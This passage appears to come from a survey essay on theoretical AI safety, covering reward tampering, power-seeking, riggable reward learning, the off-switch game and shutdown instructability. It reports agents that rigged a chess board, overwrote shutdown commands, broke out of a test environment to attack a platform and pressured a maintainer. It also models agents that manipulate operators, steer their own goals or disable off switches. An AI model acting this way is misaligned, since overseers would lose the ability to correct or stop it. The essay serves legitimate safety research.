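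4. An experiment that distinguishes this hypothesis from the intended goal is possible, and cheap whichever of the two is true.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough available actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable one at any winnable game.

The first assumption is more contentious than it looks, because it includes hypotheses about where reward comes from. Critics whom Cohen quotes doubt that a well-trained agent would think about reward at all. A chess program can win without considering anything beyond the board. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must work out what produces reward in each game and then do that. His critics answer that people manage this by starting with ideas of what counts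 as success and updating them for each game. Cohen considers the two descriptions equivalent when reward is the measure of success. His reply is convincing for agents that must learn a new goal from reward while they work, but less so for a system that has finished training and no longer receives reward.

The third assumption, about bias, can also fail. Cohen accepts that an agent that has only ever seen chessboards would probably favour "reward comes from winning" over a theory about memory cells in a computer, because the memory-cell theory requires describing the whole world outside the game. He expects economically useful agents to need a model of that world anyway.

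The fourth assumption, that experiments risk little, depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the reporting agent gets an average reward of 0.8 a week and could get 1 every week by writing its own database entries. If a test fails, the agent loses one week's reward, with no other consequences. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the total discounted reward is 8 for continuing as before, 10 for a successful test and 7.2 for a failed one. Testing is worthwhile if the agent gives the database theory a probability above 2/7. With γ at 0.99, the threshold drops to 1/26. An agent that considers only the current week needs a probability above 80%. If the operator would shut the agent down after a failed test, the threshold is 80% however far ahead the agent plans.

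Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, use short-term planning as a safeguard. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with an operator and maximizes reward only for the current episode, which ends when she leaves the room. By the time its actions can affect the outside world, it has received all the reward it was trying to maximize, so it gains nothing from power outside. They prove that the agent eventually collects reward at least as well as a human mentor and, under a further assumption, learns that changing the outside world cannot affect its reward. However, BoMAI would require far too much computation to run. The operator is also in the room with it, and if her judgement determines the reward, the agent still has a reason to influence her during the episode.

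The fifth and sixth assumptions extend the argument from tampering to control over people. Someone might restore the original database or cut off the power, so an agent seeking to secure its reward permanently has a reason to stop them. According to the University of Oxford's summary of the research, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such an agent would outcompete people for resources like energy, leaving none for growing food. That outcome requires the agent to win any such competition. The fifth assumption places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks people could prevent the agent from winning. The sixth is close to true by definition, because Cohen uses "sufficiently advanced" to mean an AI capable of taking over the world if it wanted to. He says he does not expect human-level AI to pose this risk, except by helping to build more advanced systems.

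The case for tampering rests mostly on the assumptions about hypotheses, bias and experiments that require little sacrifice, while the case for catastrophe depends more on the assumption about what is achievable. Cohen most doubts the assumptions about rational learning, bias and how much experiments would sacrifice. In estimates that he deliberately biases towards optimism, he allows a 30% chance that experiments would require too much sacrifice or be impossible for at least 30% of very advanced agents whose developers had not tried to avoid the problem. He still arrives at a probability of at least 39% for an existential catastrophe. That figure combines many personal estimates, including his guesses about which countries would pass laws against such agents.

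### From optimal policies to trained agents

The theorems about power describe optimal policies in finite MDPs. Turner and colleagues point out that learned policies are rarely optimal, that most real tasks are only partially observable, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment.

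His later work with Tadepalli replaces optimality with "retargetability", which roughly means that changing a decision-maker's parameters, such as its goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Optimality matters less than it first appears to. In the earlier example, a flawed agent that always chooses the second-best of the four outcomes would still choose B, C or D in 18 of the 24 possible orders. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* finds the same tendency in a range of decision-making models, including some that learn by interacting with an environment.

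But the counting argument holds only if the decision rule depends on the outcomes' values and not on which outcome has which value. It would not apply to a system trained to accept shutdown whatever its other goals are. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some rearrangements are more likely in practice than others. A count of possible reward functions therefore gives no probability for a particular trained network without evidence about what training tends to produce.

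Power is also an unreliable guide to what an agent will do. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal twice as often because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the convergence thesis but doubts how much it can predict, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, if an agent can either win over its operator or secure a second laboratory, neither option may give it more power in general. Tarsney thinks the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical,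 arguing that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a version of the thesis strong enough to support claims of existential risk.

An agent's power also depends on what it knows how to do. Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery, where one of the tickets would win but a buyer who doesn't know which one has little power to win. They therefore define a second measure of power, based on the best policy the agent knows. In their example there are five final outcomes, two of which are almost impossible to discover by trial and error. If the outcomes' values are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2, one that knows how to reach three outcomes has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6. By this measure, an agent that learns which arguments persuade its operator gains power even if the operator gives it no new permissions.

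Direct tests on language models use narrower measures. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reviews two of them. In one, agents playing chess against the strong program Stockfish sometimes altered the board in their favour, especially after being told that they could not win by normal play. In the other, models working through maths problems were asked to shut themselves down, and sometimes overwrote the shutdown command even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. Both tests are proxies, because a model that cheats to win one game or carries on to finish a list of problems may have no tendency to gather options useful for other tasks.

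More recent cases involve people and systems outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an agent it tested had pressured a real software maintainer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with researchers from Redwood Research and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. It judged that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

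Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in an interview that the agents had also worked hard to get better internet infrastructure, often reasoning that it was "a generic capability that might be helpful for the collective". This is closer to the convergence thesis than cheating at chess is, because the agents valued the infrastructure for uses they had not yet identified. Their interest in the scorer also resembles the first step of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument, but it concerned the score in one evaluation, so it does not show that the agents were pursuing reward in general.

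## Learning a goal from people whose answers can be steered

A value learner like Dewey's may have a reason to steer people, depending on the rule it uses to turn their answers into a goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows which rules give it that reason.

"Online" means that the agent learns its reward function while acting on it. A person's answer then affects how much reward the agent can expect, so the agent may gain by influencing the answer.

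The agent scores each complete history h as Dewey's value learner does, with reward functions R in place of his utility functions. It looks for the policy π with the largest expected score,

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R(h)

where P(h | π) is the probability that the policy leads to history h, and P(R | h) is the probability that the rule then gives to R. A policy can do well here by serving whatever goal turns out to be right. It can also do well by producing a history after which the rule favours a goal that is easy to satisfy.

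### Which parent to ask

In the paper's main example, a child will ask one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and that parent's answer decides the child's goal. Reward is easier to earn as a banker, so the banker goal gives a reward of 10 and the doctor goal gives 1. The child's belief about how its parents will answer varies between versions of the example.

Suppose the child knows that its parents agree, and thinks they are equally likely to both say "banker" or both say "doctor". Asking either parent then has an expected reward of ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5. The right career was settled before the child asked, and asking only reveals it.

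If the parents' answers are independent, each of the four pairs of answers has probability ¼. Each parent still says "banker" half the time, so asking either one is still worth 5.5. But the parents disagree in half the cases, and then the child's career depends on whom it asked. The child can't exploit this, because it doesn't know which parent would give the more profitable answer.

If a child is certain that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", it can choose the answer it gets by choosing whom to ask. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child asks the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, because it already knew what both parents would say, and it has in effect picked its own goal.

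### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

Armstrong and colleagues separate these cases with two properties. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on the environment, and the agent's evidence just helps it work out which environment it is in. Formally, there must be some η(R | μ), the probability that R is the right reward function in environment μ, such that for every reward function and every complete history

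P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(μ | h) · η(R | μ)

For the child, an environment is the pair of answers its parents would give. If the child knows that its parents agree, the equation holds, because η can make banker the right goal in environments where both would say "banker" and doctor the right goal where both would say "doctor".

When all four pairs are equally likely, no η works. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", it is equally likely to be in this environment or in the one where both parents would say "banker", and the rule makes the banker goal certain. The average of the probabilities η gives the banker goal in these two environments must then be 1, which is possible only if both are 1. So η must make the banker goal certain in the first environment. If the child asks its father instead and hears "doctor", the same reasoning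 shows that η must make the doctor goal certain there too. The two goals can't both be certain in the same environment, so the process is influenceable.

The other property, unriggability, is weaker. Averaging the reward functions after a history h, weighted by their probabilities given h, produces one mixture, Σ_R P(R | h) · R. A process is unriggable if the expected mixture is the same for every policy, from any point in the history onwards. If the four possible pairs of answers from the mother and father are equally likely, asking either parent gives an expected mixture of half banker and half doctor, so the process is unriggable. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking her gives a pure banker goal and asking him gives a pure doctor goal, so the process is riggable.

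Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) explains why. An agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability can never plan to shift them in a chosen direction. If it gives an environment a probability of 30%, an experiment might raise that to 60% or lower it to 0, but the average over the possible results has to be 30%, whatever policy the agent follows. In an uninfluenceable process, the probabilities of the goals depend only on the probabilities of the environments, so no policy can change their averages either.

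### A goal that the agent can reverse

Unriggability constrains only averages, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent gets the right goal in the right situation. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a chess game in which a coin toss decides the agent's side. On heads, the agent plays white and earns a reward if white wins. On tails, it plays black and earns a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can invert the reward without changing which side it will play.

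Each reward function has a probability of ½ whether or not the agent inverts, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that inverts gets its reward by losing, and losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. If the agent would win 60% of its games when trying to win and could lose almost all of them when trying to lose, inverting raises its expected reward from 0.6 to nearly 1.

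The paper also proves a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same mixture of goals after every complete history. It may need a larger set of environments, but these predict the same observations with the same probabilities. For the child with four equally likely pairs of answers, the replacement process assigns these goals:

| What the parents would say | Right goal in the replacement process | What it pays |
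|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 3/2 banker − 1/2 doctor | 14.5 |
| Both "doctor" | 3/2 doctor − 1/2 banker | −3.5 |
| One of each | 1/2 banker + 1/2 doctor | 5.5 |

If the mother says "banker", the first row and one of the mixed environments are equally likely, and the average of their goals is the banker goal. The expected reward is 5.5, as before.

The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds. Neither parent asked for a goal in which success as a doctor counts against the child. The two processes also give every policy the same value, so the agent's best behaviour is the same under both. The chess agent therefore still inverts its reward. The larger set of environments includes some in which the coin would land differently depending on whether the agent had inverted its reward, and including them can make the reversed goal look like a fact about the world.

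### Giving up reward to change the goal

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by the standard of every goal it might learn, a problem that unriggable processes avoid. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1, whichever goal it ends up with, and that she is still certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking her gives the child the banker goal and a score of 10 − 1 = 9, while asking him gives it the doctor goal and a score of 1, so the child asks her. Yet asking him would have scored higher by either goal, with 10 rather than 9 for banker and 1 rather than 0 for doctor. The child chooses the worse action because that action also determines which goal it is judged by, and the banker goal gives higher scores.

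Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does it. They also prove that any riggable process would lead to it for some choice of reward functions, with the rest of the process unchanged. A riggable process may therefore look harmless only because of its particular candidate goals.

### What someone would have written

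Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable, by a method the paper introduces with the example of an envelope. If people tell a new agent to maximize the reward written in an envelope an hour ago, it can find out what was written but can't change it. If they tell it to maximize whatever reward will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write the reward itself. They could also tell it to maximize the reward that someone would have written there if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but doing so reveals nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

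To apply this to any process, the designer chooses a default policy π₀ and defines

η(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h)

In each environment, the right goal is the one the original process would have reached if the agent had followed the default policy. If the child's default is to ask its mother, its goal is whatever she would say if asked, whether or not it asks her.

Armstrong and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent in a small gridworld. Money lies one square north of the agent's starting point and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. Under the banker goal, collecting the money gives a reward of 10. Under the doctor goal, collecting the stethoscope gives a reward of 1. Every move reduces the reward by 0.1. The first parent the agent visits determines its goal. If it visits neither, each goal has a probability of 50%.

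They trained the agents by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error, and ran each set-up 1,000 times. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to walk to the mother, so they counted her answer as the correct goal. These are the values of the policies that the agents converged on:

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own measure | Reward by the mother's goal | Counterfactual agent's reward |
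|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Visits the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, equally likely either way | Visits the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to collect an answer that never varies, while the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. In the second, the standard agent avoids asking the father because asking would leave it with the doctor goal and a reward of only 0.7, while not asking lets it keep a half share in the banker goal. In the third, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. The parents disagree half the time, and when they do, the agent earns no reward and is still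 penalized for its moves.

These numbers follow from the pay-offs, so the experiments illustrate the theory more than they test it. The numbers also depend on the default policy. If the default had been to walk to the father, the standard agent in the third case would have scored 5.2 by the correct goal too. The counterfactual method stops the agent from choosing whom to believe, but the designer then makes that choice by setting the default policy.

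### Tampering with feedback

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem feedback tampering, in which an agent influences how people train or update its reward function. They count it as a kind of reward-function tampering, along with rewriting the program that computes the reward. In one of their gridworlds, an agent gains a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses a point for each rock, but it can flip either sign by standing on a certain square. It gets the most reward by flipping the sign for rocks and filling the area with both diamonds and rocks.

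One remedy, similar to Hibbard's repair, is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function. As in his design, an agent that foresees a later update to that function has a reason to prevent it. An agent that ignores how the update would change its later actions doesn't resist correction, but it doesn't prepare for it either. Everitt and colleagues imagine one that gets a reward for every diamond and can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. It starts the process even if it can predict that its user wants only a million diamonds and will then change its reward function.

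An agent could instead judge its plans by the reward function that people's future feedback will produce. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, an agent has worked out that people object to stealing, but its reward function doesn't reflect this yet. It would probably steal if it judged the plan by its current reward function, but it may drop the plan if it uses the future one, because it expects a correction. However, an agent that looks ahead in this way also has a reason to corrupt the feedback, since that feedback determines the reward function it will use to judge its plans.

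One proposed test allows only policies under which the expected future probability of each reward function equals its present probability. This is close to requiring that the learning process be unriggable. Sometimes no policy passes, for example when the agent can perfectly predict what it will learn from the feedback. The counterfactual method needs no such test, but the agent cannot ask for a particular kind of guidance. It gets that guidance only if the default policy would have led to situations that produce it.

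Making a learning process unriggable can also conflict with human control. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make it unriggable, people must settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". But they want to be able to change a learning process precisely when they have failed to settle these things correctly. Everitt and colleagues propose combining uninfluenceable learning with indifference to changes in the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can then replace the process with one that keeps the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to stop her.

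### When the question shapes the answer

Everitt and Hutter describe a robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils. It asks its supervisor which she wants, but words the question so that she is very likely to say "paper clips". They add that a more intelligent learner would not be misled, because it would see that only one answer was plausible whatever she preferred.

Suppose the robot starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer either product, and its leading question gets the answer "paper clips" from 98% of people who prefer paper clips and 92% of those who prefer pencils. There is then a 95% chance that she says "paper clips". If the learning process takes her answer literally, the expected probability of the paper-clip goal rises from 50% to 95%, so the process is riggable. A process that allows for the wording raises the probability only to about 52% if she says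 "paper clips", and lowers it to 20% if she says "pencils" despite the pressure. The expected probability is still 50%, so the robot gains nothing by its choice of words.

How she would answer each possible question is therefore fixed before the robot asks, but the answer she gives depends on which question it chooses. The two parents can stand for two wordings of a question to the same person, one of which would get the answer "banker" and the other "doctor". An agent can know both answers in advance and still not know which of them reveals what she wants. The paper-clip calculation settled this by assuming that she had a preference separate from her replies and that the wording distorted it.

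Observation alone cannot supply that assumption. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and the paper proves that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The supervisor could be perfectly rational and want to do what she does, perfectly irrational and want the opposite, or want nothing and still act the same way.

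Armstrong and Mindermann show that, in any reasonable programming language, these three absurd explanations are among the shortest that fit, so an agent can't find the right one just by choosing the simplest. They argue, less formally, that a sensible account of someone's biases would be longer, since it has to record how strong each bias is and when it applies. An agent therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, such as that people answer less reliably under pressure. People make many such assumptions about each other and often agree on them, which may be why the leading question seems obviously unfair.

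### Overriding a person's goals

Armstrong and Mindermann use the same model to describe an agent that changes a person's behaviour by more drastic means than a leading question, such as propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. The agent can leave her alone or make her act as a perfect maximizer of some new reward function. Her later behaviour fits at least two explanations. Either her goals have changed and she still pursues them rationally, or her goals are the same and she no longer acts on them. In the second case, they say the agent has overridden her reward function.

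They define overriding in terms of regret, the difference between how well a person could do, as measured by her own reward function, and how well she actually does. An action overrides her reward function if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret.

An agent that is trying to serve its operator may still override her choice of goal. Suppose she scores 60 on her real goal when left to herself, which is the most anyone could. The agent could instead make her pursue an easier goal, on which she would score 100, while her score on the real goal would fall to 59.8. If the agent assigns a probability of just 1% to the hypothesis that she wants whatever it makes her pursue, the expected score from overriding her is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 59.8, or about 60.2, which is higher than 60. If she is not fully rational and scores only 50 by herself, the agent can gain 10 even without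 that 1%, by making her pursue her real goal perfectly.

Uninfluenceable learning does not rule this out. "What she wants is whatever she ends up pursuing" can be a reward function, since it scores complete histories. The agent can give it a probability of 1% in every environment and under every policy. The agent has then not steered its learning, but it still gains from changing her, because one of the goals it considers possible rewards the change. A safe learning process therefore also needs a safe set of candidate goals, and choosing that set requires deciding whether preferences that the agent has permanently changed should count.

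Regret is also an odd measure of interference. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it has no natural zero, so an agent that fails to make a person perfectly rational counts as overriding her. They acknowledge that their model does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. Their definition would count letting the operator make an honest mistake that sets back her goals as an override, but not deceiving her into the decision that best serves them.

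## The off-switch game: the person as a second player

The models described so far treat a person's answers as evidence about her goals, but they don't allow her to choose those answers in order to inform the agent. Someone who knows that a machine is learning from her can do this, for example by explaining a step or demonstrating it in a way that would be inefficient if she were working alone. An assistance game allows for this by treating her as a second player.

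*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defines the game as a Markov decision process with two decision-makers. At each step, the person chooses an action a_H and the agent chooses an action a_R. The next state depends on both actions, and both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The parameter θ represents what the person wants. It is drawn once, at the start, from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees its value. The agent always aims to maximize the person's reward, and only its beliefs about θ change. If it notices that the person wants coffee every morning, it learns to make her coffee but doesn't come to want coffee itself.

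In the paper's main example, a person makes two items, each a paper clip or a staple, and a robot then makes a larger batch of either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. She values a paper clip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that saw her do this would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she gets only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. Under the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

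Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model of assistance that treats the person as part of the environment. In that model, the person acts by a fixed rule and has no reason to teach the agent.

### An agent that can disable its off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the same four researchers use a very small assistance game to study when an agent would let a person switch it off. The agent is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It can act at once, bypassing her; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the agent off. She knows U, but the agent does not. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents this as an opening move by Nature, which draws U at random.

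Suppose the agent believes that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the person always chooses correctly, she allows the action when U is +10 and stops it when U is −20. Deferring to her is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the agent defers.

It does so because her choice depends on U. If she allowed half of all proposals regardless of their value, deferring would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the agent would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point about treating the person as "an ordinary part of the environment", meaning a random event with a fixed probability. The value of deferring then lies between the values of acting and switching off, so it can never be higher than both. The person's policy can be fixed without causing this problem, as long as it responds to what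 she wants.

"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the person is reliable, deferring to them is never worse than acting without asking or switching itself off would be for the agent. Deferring is strictly better if the agent thinks its action could be either good or bad for the person, even if it is 99% sure the action is good.

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice 20% of the time. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still the best option. With these beliefs, the agent would defer until her error rate reached three in seven. But if it becomes certain that U is +10, deferring to the same person is worth 8 and acting is worth 10, so it stops deferring. The change comes before the agent is certain:

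| Agent's probability that U is +10 | Acting | Switching off | Deferring to a person who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −11 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

The agent defers to her only when this probability is between 1/3 and 8/9. Below 1/3 it switches itself off, and above 8/9 it acts without consulting her.

The paper uses a more realistic kind of error, in which the person rarely makes mistakes when much is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. When the agent's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring, compared with its next best option, is

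Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply her probability of allowing the action rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules what the agent would have done by itself. The first term is what the agent gains because her decisions depend on U, and it grows with the agent's uncertainty about U. The second is what the agent would lose if her interventions were random. "The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not defer to the toddler, because it has little uncertainty about its task and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

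Designers can't solve the problem just by making agents more uncertain. In the paper's simulations, an agent serves its user best when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty strengthens its reason to defer but makes it less useful, and it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

### What steering the person would be worth

The reporting agent was rewarded for approval however it was obtained, but in the off-switch game approval has no value of its own. If the agent persuaded a reliable person to allow everything it proposed, deferring would be the same as acting, and the value of deferring would fall from 6 to −2. If it persuaded her to refuse everything, the value would be 0. She already allows exactly the actions that benefit her, so no change in her behaviour could raise the value above 6, and steering her would only remove the information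 the agent gets from her choice.

This conclusion depends on her being reliable. If she errs 20% of the time, deferring is worth 3.2, and the agent could gain up to 2.8 by improving her decisions. It could do this honestly by explaining the action's effects, but it could also gain from an alarming warning that made her refuse 20 percentage points more often, whether the action was good or bad. She would then allow 60% of good actions and no bad ones, which raises the value of deferring to 3.6. An agent certain that the action is worth +10 gains 2 by getting her to agree, by whatever means, though it could gain the same 2 by acting without her.

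### Fully updated deference

Much of the argument about assistance games concerns what happens once the agent has learned what it can from the person. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute between two organisations. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both papers above, favours building agents that are uncertain about what people want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, objects that this will not keep the agents under human control.

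The objection is that the agent defers only because the person knows something it doesn't. If it can learn this by observing her, it will eventually have no reason to defer. Suppose the agent in the example can ask for her opinion several times before deciding whether to give her the final say, and that each opinion has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. One favourable opinion raises the probability that U is +10 from 60% to 86%, and the agent still defers. A second raises it to 96%, and the agent acts without giving her the final say. After three favourable opinions, an unfavourable one would only bring the probability back down to 96%, so the agent would go ahead even though she had just told it not to.

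If the agent's model is correct, this is good for her, because she would make the wrong choice 20% of the time, while the agent has only a 4% chance of being wrong. A defender of assistance games can say that an agent that has really learned what she wants doesn't need an off switch.

But people also want an off switch in case the designers have made a mistake. If the agent's candidate goals don't include what the person wants, more evidence will only make it confident in a wrong one. The 2022 essay describes a hypothetical AI that intends to fill the universe with paper clips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to ask people about colours, but none to let them stop the project. Similarly, an agent that gives no probability to the harm its action would cause will interpret every refusal as the person's mistake.

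The dispute therefore depends on whether a designer can specify a learning procedure and a set of candidate goals that lead the agent to the right answer given enough evidence. If the designer can, it is harmless for the agent to stop deferring, but otherwise it stops just when the person most needs to correct it. The agent's uncertainty about goals gives her no extra protection against errors in how it resolves that uncertainty.

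The agent may also disable the switch before it has learned everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the switch is the only source of information about U. If the agent had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about U from that source and then decide for itself.

### Turning two players back into one

Finding the best pair of policies for an assistance game is hard, and the usual methods begin by reducing the game to a problem with one decision-maker. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who gives each player a rule before the person learns θ. The coordinator faces a partially observable MDP, which is much easier to solve than a general game of this kind. However, this assumes that somebody can program both players, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality".

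*AssistanceZero* takes the more practical approach of fixing the person's policy, π_H(a_H | s, θ), and looking for the agent's best response. The agent's problem is again a partially observable MDP, with θ as a hidden part of the state. The person is again part of the environment, as in the reduction to a transition function, but her behaviour now depends on what she wants.

Someone has to specify that dependence. When the agent sees her take action a_H, it updates its belief by

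P(θ | a_H) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · P(θ)

so everything it learns about her goals depends on the assumed policy. If the policy is wrong, the agent can reason perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, her behaviour alone can't reveal which policy is right.

In the off-switch game, some mistakes about the person's policy matter more than others. Suppose the agent thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise, and believes she is perfectly reliable, but she actually errs 20% of the time. Deferring is worth 3.2 rather than the 6 the agent expects, but it is still the right choice. Now suppose the agent puts the probability at 0.9 and believes she errs 20% of the time, but she is actually perfectly reliable. Deferring would be worth 9, but the agent values it at 6.8 and acts alone, for 7. Because the agent underestimated her reliability, she loses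 2 points and her control over the decision. The agent could also know her error rate but wrongly assume that her errors are independent. With a 20% error rate, one favourable opinion raises the probability that U is +10 from 60% to 86%, at which the agent should still defer. If a second favourable opinion relied on the same misleading document as the first, it adds nothing, and the agent should keep deferring.

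*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two mistakes a robot can make about whether a person is teaching it. A literal person acts as she would if nobody were learning from her, and a pedagogic person chooses actions that inform the robot. The paper proves that, in any game with a shared reward, a robot that wrongly assumes the person is literal does better than one that wrongly assumes she is pedagogic. In the office-supplies example with θ at 0.49, a pedagogic person makes one of each. A robot that takes this literally concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which is what she wanted. If she is literal and makes two staples, a robot that expects to be taught infers that she clearly prefers staples and makes 90 more.

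### Defining control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, try to specify what would keep a person in control without assuming that her choices are reliable or even nearly reliable. In their model, the agent first does something that may influence her. She then decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent decides whether to comply. Their example is a chatbot whose objective is to keep people talking. It could shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or it could open a new chat window after she asks.

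They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if she requests shutdown, the agent and any other agents it has created shut down.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that she requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she would expect to be worse off if it continued.
- Caution: shutting the agent down would leave her with an expected utility of at least 0, which stands for a neutral outcome.

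The third condition closes a loophole. Without it, an agent could make itself so indispensable that she would never want to stop it.

Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent never makes her worse off than neutral, on average. If stopping the agent would be better for her, she asks it to stop and it does. Otherwise, letting it continue is at least as good as stopping it. She therefore does at least as well as she would if the agent always shut down, which is worth at least 0 to her because the agent is cautious.

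"Shutdown alignment" is a weaker property that requires the agent to shut down whenever doing so would leave the person better off, whether or not she asks. An agent that manipulates her and then does the opposite of what she says can qualify if it has worked out what is good for her, but she has no control over it. To show this, Carey and Everitt change the person's values and behaviour and check whether she still does at least as well as she would if the agent shut down. They prove that an agent passes this test for every change that leaves her vigilant if, and only if, it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The manipulative agent fails because, if all she wants is for the agent to obey her, she gets a utility of −1, compared with 0 from shutdown.

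Assistance games aim at the weaker property, and an example in the paper's appendix shows how that can go wrong. An operator wants one of three things, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with equal probability, and the agent can do any of them. If the agent leaves her alone, she asks for what she wants. If it manipulates her, she asks for the next number up, or for 0 if she wants 2. An agent that knows this can manipulate her and still work out exactly what she wants from her request.

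In a second version of the game, manipulation affects the operator differently, and the agent has to add one to decode her request. (The paper's text describes this operator as reporting accurately even after manipulation, which doesn't match its decoding rule.) These are the operator's expected utilities:

| Agent's policy | If the agent is right about the operator | If she is the other kind |
|---|---|---|
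| Manipulate her, then decode her request | More than 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Leave her alone and obey | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 |

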